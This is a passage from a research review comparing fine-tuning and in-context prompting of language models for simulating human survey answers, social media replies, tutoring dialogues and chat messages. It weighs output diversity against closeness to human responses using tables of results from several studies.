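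### Three studies in which output narrowed

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with one of the same surveys. They fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on WVS answers from 14 countries, then had each model answer 31 questions as 80 different people per country. Training was a single pass over 24,324 examples.

They scored alignment by how close each answer came to the human reference for that person, with partial credit for a nearby answer on a scale. Fine-tuning raised it for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. They scored diversity by how much answers differed between people from different countries. That fell sharply:

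| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Chose people's most common answer, before | Chose people's most common answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 41% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 41% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 42% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 39% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 40% | 55% |
| People | 37.9 | 37.9 | 50% | 50% |

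The fine-tuned models used an average of 1.1 to 1.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning compresses cultural information into a small part of the network. As evidence, they report that the sets of most active neurons before and after fine-tuning usually overlapped by less than 10%, though they acknowledge that this isn't a rigorous test of the cause.

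They also warn that fine-tuning harms minority groups, citing the worst-matched group of Nigerians as their example. With the full training set, alignment for that group fell in three models and rose in the other three. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. Alignment fell in all six models only when the training set left out the United States and Australia.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found a smaller loss of diversity on the same survey. Supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5 9B raised the share of exact matches with respondents' answers from 38.4% to 52.9%. The standard deviation of the model's answers fell from 73% to 68% of the standard deviation of people's answers.

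The third study concerns open-ended writing. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained six models on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with responses written by an older OpenAI model. They measured diversity with self-BLEU, where a higher score means more repetition. On short stories, self-BLEU rose from 9–14 to 22–25 for five of the models and fell from 25 to 22 for the sixth, Qwen3 8B. On short instructions, it rose for all six. Quality, as scored by an AI judge, also rose in every case.

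Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that standard supervised fine-tuning inherently reduces diversity, whereas Skobelev and colleagues conclude that it has no inherent bias in either direction. The two conclusions can't both be right as general statements, but the measurements may be compatible.

### Temperature and the missing human level

Zhang and colleagues generated every answer at a temperature of 0, so the model gave only the most probable answer for each person it imitated. Suppose that in every country 60% of people answer "yes" and 40% answer "no". Two people from different countries then disagree 48% of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities answers "yes" for everyone at temperature 0, so its diversity is zero. It also gives the most common answer more often than people do, as the fine-tuned models did.

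The sharp fall therefore shows that the models' top answers came to depend less on the person they were imitating, not that fine-tuning narrowed their probability distributions. This matters to anyone who uses a model at a temperature of 0, but measuring response diversity in the usual sense requires repeated samples for the same prompt.

Temperature can't fully explain some of the errors. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat" and 27% chose "do not trust very much". Nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". Always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored higher on the study's alignment measure. The training data may have contributed, because the researchers selected it for varied answers, so its proportions may differ from the population's.

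Ziaei also used a temperature of 0 for the main results, but tested a temperature of 1 on two models fine-tuned on survey answers with DPO, a form of preference training. The spread of their answers barely increased, from 50% to 51% of the spread in people's answers for one model and from 62% to 65% for the other. This means the models' probabilities had become narrow. The test didn't include the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, so its smaller loss of spread could still be an effect of temperature.

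Any method that makes one best guess per person tends to produce answers that vary less than people's real answers, because two people with the same age, country and education often disagree but get the same best guess. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found this loss of variation in conventional supervised prediction models as well as in language models. The language models were less accurate than the supervised models, but their answers had a more realistic spread.

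The writing study has a different gap: it compares each fine-tuned model only with its starting model. More repetition after fine-tuning could mean that the model has become too narrow, or that its output was too scattered before. The starting models wrote worse stories, and incoherent text can score as highly diverse on self-BLEU. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring self-BLEU across several reference responses to each prompt.

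On short stories, the six models started with self-BLEU scores between 9 and 25, and all of them, even the exception, Qwen3 8B, ended between 22 and 25. These similar final scores suggest that the training data and the task largely determined where the models ended, which is what we would expect if they were all approaching the same target. That target is the output of a single older model, which may be less varied than people's writing. Similarly, the Olmo 3 models trained on two related teachers became narrow.

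### Too little data and too many passes

A small training set can cause narrowing, as it did in Qwen3.5 2B, but it doesn't easily explain Zhang and colleagues' result. Their training set included each answer with three paraphrases of the question, so it had about 8,100 distinct answers, or roughly 260 per question. Skobelev and colleagues needed only about 3,000 examples to get close to people's diversity on the same survey. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, descriptions of people and training settings, but temperature is a more likely explanation than a lack of data.

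Repeated passes through the data are a separate risk. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, not on the whole population. If a prompt appears with just one answer, the model can reduce the loss on that example to zero by always giving that answer. On the first pass, the model has to predict answers it hasn't seen, but on later passes it can increasingly lower the loss by memorizing them.

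*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) measured entropy on 40 test problems as supervised fine-tuning continued. Averaged over three training runs, entropy fell from 0.227 after one pass to 0.120 after 5.8 passes, though in one run it rose from 0.137 after 2.9 passes to 0.192 after 3.8.

Some of this loss of diversity is unavoidable if the model is getting better at a task with few good answers. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) separates the unavoidable loss from the rest in models that play simple games. It calculates the most varied play possible at each level of accuracy. In most cases, diversity fell much faster than accuracy rose during the first few training passes, and it fell further than accuracy required.

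Neither study compares the model's output with the spread of people's answers, so they show that output became more concentrated but not that it missed a human target. In the survey experiment, three passes weren't harmful when data was plentiful, since all twelve final ratios were between 0.99 and 1.02. Researchers can usually limit memorization by stopping training when the loss on held-out answers starts to rise.

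### One answer per prompt, several answers, or the most common one

Most fine-tuning datasets contain one response per prompt, even when many would be acceptable. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, worked out when it helps to include more. With N prompts and K responses to each, the random error in the average training loss has a variance of

V_prompt / N + V_response / (N × K)

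V_prompt is how much the average loss differs between prompts, and V_response is how much the loss differs between responses to the same prompt. Suppose both equal 1 and there are 1,000 prompts. One response per prompt gives a variance of 0.0020 and ten give 0.0011, but adding more responses can't bring it below 0.0010. Using 10,000 different prompts with one response each would give 0.0002, with the same number of examples as ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

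One response per prompt is therefore not a flaw in itself. If prompts and responses cost the same, it is better to collect more prompts. Extra responses are worthwhile when prompts are expensive, and the best number under a fixed budget is

K\* = √((V_response / V_prompt) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a response))

With equal variances and prompts that cost 100 times as much as responses, the best choice is ten responses per prompt. In experiments on several datasets, Amin and colleagues found that using several responses per prompt improved the match to the full range of responses, especially when responses varied widely and few prompts were similar.

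Similar prompts can substitute for repeated ones, because the model is then trained on different answers to nearly the same question. The survey data is an extreme case, with an average of about 12,500 answers per question in the full GSS training set, although each example contains only one. Instruction datasets such as Alpaca cover many unrelated requests, so they contain much less information about how answers to any one request vary.

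Which responses a dataset includes matters more than how many. Unlike random selection, selection by quality rating does not preserve the target's proportions. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C, and someone collects five answers to each prompt in the invented survey and keeps only the highest rated. At least one of the five is A in 97% of cases, so 97% of the training answers are A. A model that copies this dataset perfectly has a collision ratio of 2.5 relative to people. More data selected the same way can't correct this, because the model already matches its training distribution.

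Keeping only people's most common answer is more extreme still. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, compared this directly with keeping all the answers. They used 55 short texts in which about 40 people had guessed each next word. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which is a base model, and an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, then tested both on texts left out of training. For each position they sampled 40 words from the model and calculated the total variation from people's guesses:

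| Training data | GPT-2 | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| The word the text's author actually used | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| People's most common guess | 0.556 | 0.563 |
| All of people's guesses | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| One half of the people compared with the other half | 0.443 | 0.443 |

The last row is a rough guide to the best achievable score. A perfect model could score somewhat lower, because each half contains only about 20 people and small groups differ more by chance.

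Training Mistral on all the guesses closed 85% of the distance to that level, compared with 67% for training on the most common guess. Its answers also became much more varied, the opposite of what Klypa and Cherednichenko found. For GPT-2, which started closer to people, keeping all the guesses helped by barely more than the variation between training runs.

Fine-tuning on the most common guesses still helped a great deal, even though a model that fit them perfectly would have no variety. Mistral started so far off target that learning which words people expect reduced its error more than the missing variety increased it. Moving closer to the target therefore doesn't prove that the training data had the right spread.

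Training on the author's own word hardly changed either model. Authors' choices and readers' guesses are different targets, so this result doesn't show that one answer per prompt is useless. In a separate test with GPT-2, Groot and colleagues found that using 16 guesses per position worked about as well as using all 40.

Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that fine-tuning reduces diversity because it neglects rare patterns in the training data and makes the model forget what it knew before. Loss functions altered to address these problems did produce more varied output. This supports their explanation only weakly, because a loss that discourages very confident predictions can add variety whatever caused the narrowing.

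### How far the gains extend to unseen questions

Skobelev and colleagues tested the models on people left out of the training data, but not on new questions. A model could do well on that test by learning the usual split of opinion on each question, which wouldn't be enough to simulate a survey that nobody has run yet.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* used 1,506 multiple-choice questions about Americans' opinions to test whether fine-tuning a small Llama model also helps on questions it wasn't trained on. The training loss used the percentage of people who chose each answer instead of one person's answer. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and people's answers fell from 0.22 before fine-tuning to 0.12 on training questions and 0.13 on unseen ones, so nearly all of the gain carried over to new questions.

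Adjusting the starting model's temperature reduced the distance less than fine-tuning did. The best single temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing people's answers in advance. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model something about which answers people prefer, beyond how spread out their answers are.

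Larger tests also found that fine-tuning moves output toward the target. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) fine-tuned four models on one family of American opinion surveys. Compared with the best alternative methods, the distance from people's answers was 32% to 46% lower on unseen topics and 39% to 42% lower on questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a different family of surveys. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) also found gains on countries and questions left out of training, though unseen questions were harder than unseen countries.

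Fine-tuning on one topic helps most with related topics. When the *Family Feud* study trained its model on one topic and tested it on others, the distance to the target fell for all but one combination of topics. Some of the largest drops were on trust in institutions, after training on questions about politics or COVID-19.

Ziaei's results are less encouraging. That study trained on 15 WVS questions and tested on six others. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 1.01 to 0.89, so the model's answers moved closer to people's even as their spread shrank. But its accuracy was 52.9%, almost the same as the 52.6% from always choosing each question's most common answer. An untuned base model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the lowest distance in the study, 0.52, although its answers were more spread out than people's. This shows that a suitable starting model can matter more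 than fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning is worse, because Llama 3.1 70B is much larger than Qwen 3.5 9B.

Fine-tuning can also bring the variance of a model's answers close to that of human answers without matching their distribution. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a study whose methods were fixed in advance, fine-tuning raised the average variance of simulated answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 for people. But a statistical test still found differences between simulated and human answers on at least 21 of the 22 questions. Such tests can detect small differences in large samples, so some of these differences may not matter. Fine-tuning also didn't improve how well the model ranked the questions by their average answer.

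Open-ended answers are harder because the model has to produce the right options as well as their proportions. On *Family Feud* questions, fine-tuning reduced total variation from 0.74 to 0.67 for unseen questions and to 0.60 for training questions. It also reduced the share of unseen questions for which none of the model's 100 sampled answers matched anything people had said, from about 30% to 20%.

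Fine-tuning that improves a model on the target task can also make it worse at other tasks. After training on *Family Feud* answers, which are only a few words long, the same model often told the first line of a joke and stopped before the punchline. Groot and colleagues asked Mistral 55 factual questions, each with a single correct word as its answer. It produced that word 59% of the time before fine-tuning and 13% after training on all of people's guesses. Training on the researchers' own words instead also lowered the rate, to 23%, so most of the damage came from the next-word prediction training itself, not from the variety of the answers.

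## What side-by-side comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned models found

Most of the fine-tuning experiments described so far compare the trained model with the original model, given no examples in its prompt. Comparing fine-tuning with in-context learning requires running both on the same task. Researchers have done this for social media replies, tutoring sessions, private chats and requests to an assistant, but few measured diversity as well as closeness to a target.

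### Replies on social media

The X experiment by Münker and colleagues comes closest to the example of the commenters. For ordinary users' replies, the prompt contained some of the user's earlier exchanges. For politicians' posts, it was built around a topic and the politician's name and party. The main text gives neither the number of examples per prompt nor the number of training pairs left after filtering. The researchers compared 100 generated messages with the real ones in each of ten test runs. In each cell, the prompted model comes first and the fine-tuned model second:

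| Task | BLEU (higher is closer) | Embedding distance (lower is closer) | Length relative to the real message |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 / 0.085 | 2.02 / 1.46 | 1.63 / 1.00 |
| English replies | 0.019 / 0.239 | 2.01 / 1.43 | 1.32 / 0.92 |
| German posts | 0.009 / 0.025 | 2.53 / 1.50 | 1.14 / 1.02 |
| German replies | 0.005 / 0.021 | 3.86 / 2.89 | 1.96 / 0.79 |

Fine-tuning reduced the embedding distance by 25% to 41%. The researchers also ran classifiers on the real and generated messages and correlated the scores. After fine-tuning, the correlation for sentiment in English replies rose from 0.39 to 0.59, but the correlation for hate speech in English posts fell from 0.33 to 0.20.

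The BLEU score of 0.239 for English replies is surprisingly high, since a stranger's exact words are hard to predict. A later study by the same group used larger models on similar data, and its fine-tuned models reached only about 0.08. The two scores may have been calculated slightly differently. The later study also kept each user's replies entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The earlier one describes its test messages only as unseen during training, so the same users may appear in both sets. It also selected the most active users, who may repeat themselves. Some of the apparent gain could therefore come from stock phrases that the model learned from the same people.

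That later study, by Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, also separates the effects of the two methods. The researchers fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters each (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral) on 3,800 users per language and tested them on 650 others. They ran Llama in English with and without examples, which were up to 29 of the person's earlier exchanges. The table shows the average cosine distance between the generated reply and the real one:

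| | No examples | Up to 29 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0.615 | 0.428 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.418 | 0.399 |

In-context learning or fine-tuning alone achieved about 90% of the reduction that the two achieved together. Much of that reduction probably came from basic adaptation to the platform. Without either method, the model's replies were 4.4 times as long as real ones, and about five examples were enough to stabilize its output.

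The fine-tuned model had never seen the test users, so without examples it could only imitate how people on X write in general. Adding a person's own history brought its replies closer to the target by only 0.019. For imitating a group, fine-tuning alone and prompting with examples both nearly matched the best result.

The advantage of fine-tuning also depended on the language. In this comparison, every prompt contained the person's history and a short biography that another model had written from it. The ranges cover the three models:

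| Language | Distance, prompted | Distance, fine-tuned | BLEU, prompted | BLEU, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.418–0.424 | 0.397–0.408 | 0.038–0.053 | 0.081–0.083 |
| German | 0.505–0.509 | 0.502–0.512 | 0.046–0.065 | 0.087–0.095 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.578–0.583 | 0.597–0.610 | 0.003–0.007 | 0.008–0.010 |

In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning moved all three models' replies further in meaning from the real comments, while BLEU rose slightly. An embedding model built for Luxembourgish gave the same result. Schwager and colleagues suggest that the models learned what comments look like but didn't know the language well enough to learn what they say. Shorter replies don't obviously explain the greater distance, because fine-tuning shortened Ministral's replies the most, from 3.0 to 1.1 times the length of the real comments, but increased their distance the least.

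The researchers generated five replies to each test prompt, which would have allowed a rough estimate of response diversity, but they reported only closeness.

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, do report something about variety. They gave Qwen3 8B three earlier exchanges per prompt, both before and after fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples per language. Then they generated one reply to each of 1,000 test prompts at a temperature of 0.6. To compare the replies with people's, they averaged various features over each set of texts and calculated the similarity of the averages. The prompted model again comes first:

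| Features | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity, readability, bias and similar measures of style | 0.841 / 0.896 | 0.791 / 0.805 |
| Grammar and types of names mentioned | 0.942 / 0.982 | 0.950 / 0.975 |
| Topic, emotion and sentiment | 0.975 / 0.982 | 0.970 / 0.987 |
| Clusters of similar texts | 0.898 / 0.962 | 0.802 / 0.971 |

The fine-tuned model was closer to people in all eight comparisons. A classifier was also worse at identifying its English replies. It scored 0.64 on fine-tuned replies and 0.80 on prompted ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

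The prompted replies covered a wider range of topics than people's replies and were more often positive. This fits the common view that prompted models produce varied responses that are far from the target. However, the researchers pooled single replies to many different posts, so they measured diversity across prompts, not diversity among replies to the same post.

### A small fine-tuned model against a large prompted one

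In the social media experiments, both methods started from the same model. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, instead compared small fine-tuned models with a much more capable prompted one. The task was to predict what a middle-school student would say next in an online math tutoring session. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, received one complete example dialogue in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,147 dialogues, then tested all the models on 382 others:

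| What the score compares with the real student's turn | GPT-4.1 with one example | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Type of turn, such as an answer or a question | 0.509 | 0.667 |
| Whether the answer is correct | 0.599 | 0.567 |
| The particular mistake, when the student made one | 0.032 | 0.066 |
| Estimated change in the student's knowledge | 0.814 | 0.877 |
| Meaning (embedding similarity) | 0.592 | 0.738 |
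| Wording (ROUGE-L) | 0.194 | 0.321 |
| How well the turn leads to the tutor's real response | 0.191 | 0.204 |

The fine-tuned model did better on six of the seven measures, even though the prompted model's example was chosen using some information about later parts of the test dialogue. The researchers picked the training dialogue whose summary was most similar to a summary of the test dialogue, which included those later parts.

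The exception is correctness, where GPT-4.1 agreed with individual students more often than the fine-tuned models did, because it mostly gave correct answers and these were also the most common kind among real students. The same bias toward the most common answer favored the model that always answered "magazines". The fine-tuned models' overall proportion of correct answers was still closer to the students'.

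In a smaller test, three people with experience teaching or tutoring math judged 190 turns, comparing GPT-4.1, prompted without an example, to the 8-billion-parameter model after additional preference training. Here the fine-tuned model also did slightly better on correctness, 0.64 against 0.61. The researchers think this is because the judges often didn't count GPT-4.1's wordy replies as answers.

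When GPT-4.1 received a summary of how the student behaved in the test dialogue itself, it became much better at predicting mistakes but still didn't match the student's style well, and its embedding similarity rose only to 0.603. Real students wrote an average of 4.1 words per turn. GPT-4.1 with one example wrote too much, at 10.9 words, and the fine-tuned model with preference training wrote too little, at 2.3.

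Scarlatos and colleagues observed that the models' responses were too uniform across students, though they did not measure diversity. Some real students are talkative, some barely respond, and some sound helpless throughout, and none of the methods reproduced these differences well.

### Imitating one person in private chats

For *REALTALK* (2025), Lee, Maharana and colleagues recruited ten people aged 18 to 25, who each chatted with two partners over about three weeks. For each person, the researchers fine-tuned a language model on one of the two conversations, tested it on the other, and compared it with the same model without fine-tuning. Both models saw the earlier part of the test conversation, including the person's own messages, but no separate worked examples. Full conversations averaged about 900 turns.

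Fine-tuning made no significant difference to content. Similarity of wording was 0.14 with both methods, and similarity of meaning was 0.76 for the prompted model and 0.78 for the fine-tuned one. The style of the messages changed much more:

| Match with the person's real message | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reflect on the person's own feelings or thoughts? | 62% | 77% |
| Does it check understanding or follow up? | 40% | 62% |
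| Sentiment | 53% | 59% |
| Emotion | 43% | 46% |
| Average error in empathy score (lower is better) | 1.80 | 1.24 |

Intimacy was the only style measure that didn't improve, with its average error rising from 0.06 to 0.07. Lee and colleagues say this is because intimacy depends on both people in a conversation.

The result for content is unsurprising, because what someone says next often depends on what happened to them that day, which neither a longer prompt nor more training can supply. Giving the untuned model more of the conversation didn't consistently improve its imitation of style either. This may be the same plateau seen when assistants imitated ordinary people's emails and blogs.

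The researchers found that real people expressed a wider range of emotions than speakers in chats generated entirely by language models. But they didn't compare the diversity of the prompted and fine-tuned models' output, so the study can't show whether the closer match in style came with less variety.

### When fine-tuning made text easier to detect

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from fine-tuning. They had nine openly available models write replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit at a temperature of 0.8, and trained a classifier to tell these replies from human ones. Lower classifier accuracy means more humanlike text, and 50% is no better than guessing.

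The researchers added one component at a time:

| Added to the previous version | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A description of the user | Little change, sometimes a slight increase |
| Ten of the user's earlier replies | Fell by about 2 to 6 points |
| Relevant earlier posts by the user | Fell by about 2 to 10 points |
| Fine-tuning on the full training set | Varied widely, with large increases for some models |

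The increases were mainly in base models. Instruction-tuned models were easier to detect at the start and often benefited from fine-tuning. This fits the earlier contrast between broad base models and assistants with a strong default voice.

However, the last step measures what fine-tuning adds to an already detailed prompt, because the fine-tuned models still had the description, the examples and the earlier posts in their prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that examples work better than fine-tuning. Schwager and colleagues also found that fine-tuning added little when the prompt contained examples, although it helped a great deal without them. Malu and colleagues found in translation that fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of examples, which could explain why some models got worse.

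Pagan and colleagues also report a conflict between sounding human and saying what the person really said. For each model, they compared the version that was hardest to detect with the version that had only a description of the user. The median similarity in meaning to the real reply fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. (The paper gives slightly different figures elsewhere, but they fall on all three platforms there too.)

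Lower similarity to a single human reply doesn't necessarily mean a model's responses are worse, because scores based on one reference reply favor repetitive, typical answers. Checking whether this explains the drop would require several people's replies to the same post.

A second test by the same researchers suggests that matching the real reply's meaning and sounding human are mostly unrelated goals rather than opposed ones. Each model wrote 20 candidate replies. The researchers picked the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply and, separately, the one a classifier scored as most human. The two picks matched about 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. If the most humanlike replies were usually the furthest in meaning, the picks should have matched less than 5% of the time.

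Choosing the most humanlike candidate barely changed similarity to the real reply, which was 0.17 on X, compared with 0.16 without selection, and 0.19 on Reddit, compared with 0.20. Choosing by meaning raised similarity to 0.32 on X and 0.36 on Reddit, but that method requires access to the real reply. Optimizing only humanlikeness or only similarity won't achieve both, but these results don't show that improving one must worsen the other.

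The study doesn't report response diversity, although 20 candidates per prompt would have been enough to measure it. The only indirect evidence is that selecting the most humanlike candidate helped Qwen2.5 7B Instruct very little, which the researchers suggest is because its 20 replies were too similar.

### Equal numbers of examples

The comparisons so far gave fine-tuning thousands of examples and in-context learning between one and a few dozen. Zhao and colleagues instead gave both methods the same instructions and answers, using two base models, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Llama 3.1 8B. The target was good assistant behavior, which GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. These scores measure quality, not how close answers come to what particular people would write.

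On the first turn, in-context learning and fine-tuning scored almost the same with Mistral up to about 50 examples. Beyond that, only fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama, in-context learning was better from 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match in-context learning's best score with 20 to 30.

The choice of examples also mattered. With Llama, three standard examples gave a first-turn score of 6.95, and adding three that the researchers selected by testing many candidates raised it to 7.81. Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 8.27. The researchers selected the added examples using the same benchmark questions as the final test, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

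Fine-tuning did clearly better on the second turn, where the user follows up on the first answer. In-context learning got worse on this turn as the number of examples grew, and eventually fell below the base model given no examples. The examples all had one turn, and the prompted models seem to have copied that format too closely. When the researchers extended the three standard examples to two turns, Llama's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The fine-tuned models handled second turns well despite also training only on single-turn examples.

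This is strong evidence that in-context learning isn't inherently worse than fine-tuning at reaching a target. With a few good examples, it can equal or beat fine-tuning on the same data, at least when the target is a general style of answering that the base model already knows from its training text. This may not hold when the target is an unfamiliar group that the model has to imitate.

The experiment couldn't measure response diversity, because the researchers used a temperature of 0. They tested other settings separately with Mistral. With examples in the prompt, the base model maintained its quality at nearly every setting, but not at a temperature of 1 with no limit on improbable tokens. The official instruction-tuned model did well at all of them. A prompted base model may therefore give good answers at a low temperature but worse ones at the setting researchers usually use to measure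 diversity.

### The few studies that measured both scores

Testing the common view directly requires measuring both response diversity and closeness to the target, for both in-context learning and fine-tuning. Few studies have done this. The survey experiments by Skobelev and colleagues aren't a substitute, because their prompts described people instead of giving example answers.

*Exploring the Reasoning Depth of Small Language Models in Software Architecture* (2026) comes closest to comparing prompted and fine-tuned models on both diversity and closeness to a target. It tests small models on open-ended software design problems without examples, with a few examples and after fine-tuning. It reports a score for diversity of meaning and a score for compliance. The compliance score is closer to a measure of validity than to a measure of how well responses match people's answers.

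Examples didn't affect diversity and compliance consistently across models. For SmolLM2 1.7B, they raised compliance by 14.6 percentage points and diversity by 18.7%. In other models, diversity rose but compliance fell. Among models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the one with the most diverse output without examples was also the least compliant, so its diversity probably came from bad proposals.

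Fine-tuning brought most of the models to a similar level of diversity, between 0.38 and 0.45. The survey models also converged after training on the same data, but their diversity could be compared with a known human level. With one model, fine-tuning led to worse compliance than in-context learning. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 24.3 points lower on compliance after fine-tuning than with examples in its prompt, and its diversity remained above that of most of the others.

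The results in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) contradict the common view more clearly. The task was to imitate people who use a chatbot. UserLM-8B is a model with 8 billion parameters fine-tuned for this purpose on WildChat, according to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026). The other method was to instruct an assistant, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, to behave like a user:

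| Measure | Prompted GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words in opening messages, as a share of all words | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Overlap with the description of what the user wants | not given here | 2.7% | 1.7% |

The fine-tuned model's messages were more varied than the prompted model's and closer to those of real users, whose variety of wording they matched almost exactly. A detector of AI-generated text rated messages from the fine-tuned user models 77% to 81% likely to be human-written, compared with 90% for real users' messages. The assistants prompted to act as users returned to the assistant's role in 20% to 60% of conversations.

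The earlier results on assistants with a strong default voice would predict this. But the diversity score measures only wording, and it tends to be higher for shorter messages. The systems compared also differ in both method and starting model, and GPT-4o is now old.

Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, studied variety among answers to the same question, which is closer to response diversity. They used instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and answers people had written on forums. Describing a persona in the prompt changed the models' average style but restored less of the variation among people who answer the same question. Fine-tuning directly on people's answers restored both the average style and the variation more consistently than the other methods, including on subjects outside the training data.

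That advantage depends on giving every human answer equal weight in training. When Yuan and colleagues gave more weight to answers readers preferred, the models assigned lower probability to unseen human answers. Favoring the less popular answers had the same effect, and unequal weights assigned at random were at least as harmful.

Both results favor fine-tuning on diversity and closeness to the target, but they test prompts with instructions or descriptions. Examples might have brought out more variety, as they did for the instruction-tuned models tested by Sorensen and colleagues. No comparison combines the same starting model, examples in the prompt, repeated samples for each prompt and a human baseline for diversity, so the claim that in-context learning is more diverse has hardly been tested directly. The claim that it is less aligned has considerable support, with exceptions.

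### Results by task

In this table, "unknown" means that the study doesn't report a diversity score for the two methods.

| Study | Task | Starting model | Closer to the target | More varied | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Münker and colleagues, 2025 | Posts and replies on X | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Fine-tuned | Unknown | Diversity |
| Schwager and colleagues | Comments in three languages | Three 8B instruction-tuned models | Fine-tuned in English; about equal in meaning in German; prompted in meaning in Luxembourgish | Unknown | Diversity |
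| Münker and colleagues, 2026 | Replies on X | Qwen3 8B | Fine-tuned | Prompted, in topics across prompts | Diversity within a prompt |
| Scarlatos and colleagues | Students' turns in tutoring | GPT-4.1 (prompted); Llama 3B and 8B (fine-tuned) | Fine-tuned, except on correctness | Unknown | Diversity |
| Lee and colleagues | Private chats | The same model for both methods | Fine-tuned in style; no clear difference in content | Unknown | Diversity of the two methods' output |
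| Pagan and colleagues | Replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit | Nine base and instruction-tuned models | Examples helped; adding fine-tuning had mixed effects | Unknown | Diversity; fine-tuning without examples |
| Zhao and colleagues | Requests to an assistant | Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models | Equal or prompted with few examples; fine-tuned on second turns | Unknown | Diversity; match with people's answers |
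| *Exploring the Reasoning Depth of Small Language Models in Software Architecture* | Software design | Several small models | Depended on the model | No clear winner | Match with people's spread of answers |
| *Flipping the Dialogue* | Messages from chatbot users | GPT-4o (prompted); an 8B model (fine-tuned) | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, in wording | Diversity of meaning |
| Yuan and colleagues | Answers to forum questions | Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | Effect of examples in the prompt |

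## Ways to raise one score without losing the other

Raising the temperature makes almost any model's output more varied but usually also worse, so it only trades closeness to the target for diversity. A real improvement raises one without lowering the other.

### Temperature sweeps and trade-off curves

A temperature sweep shows whether one model is better than another or just has a different balance of the two scores. The researcher samples each model at several temperatures, computes both scores each time and plots closeness against diversity. If one model has a higher closeness score at every level of diversity, that model is better. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much diversity the researcher needs.

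*Language GANs Falling Short* proposed this in 2018. Many researchers were then building text generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network writes text and another tries to distinguish it from real text. On a test with artificial data, published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74 and an ordinary language model scored 9.40, where lower is better. But the score ignored diversity, and lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 cut its score to 5.50. In the sweeps, ordinary models matched or beat the GANs at every level of diversity.

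In 2020, Zhang and colleagues compared sampling methods for GPT-2 using human ratings of nearly 10,000 samples. The methods had similar quality when diversity was high, but nucleus sampling was best when quality mattered more.

The scattered model from the invented survey shows what temperature can't do:

| Temperature | Probability of A, B and C, each | Effective number | Expected match | Total variation |
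|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 6.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 4.92 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Close to 0 | 33% | 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Lowering the temperature removes answers that nobody gives, so the output becomes less varied and closer to the target. But the model gives A, B and C equal probability, and they stay equal at every temperature. Because A is more common than C in the target, total variation never falls below 0.17. Reducing it further requires new information, from examples in the prompt or from training.

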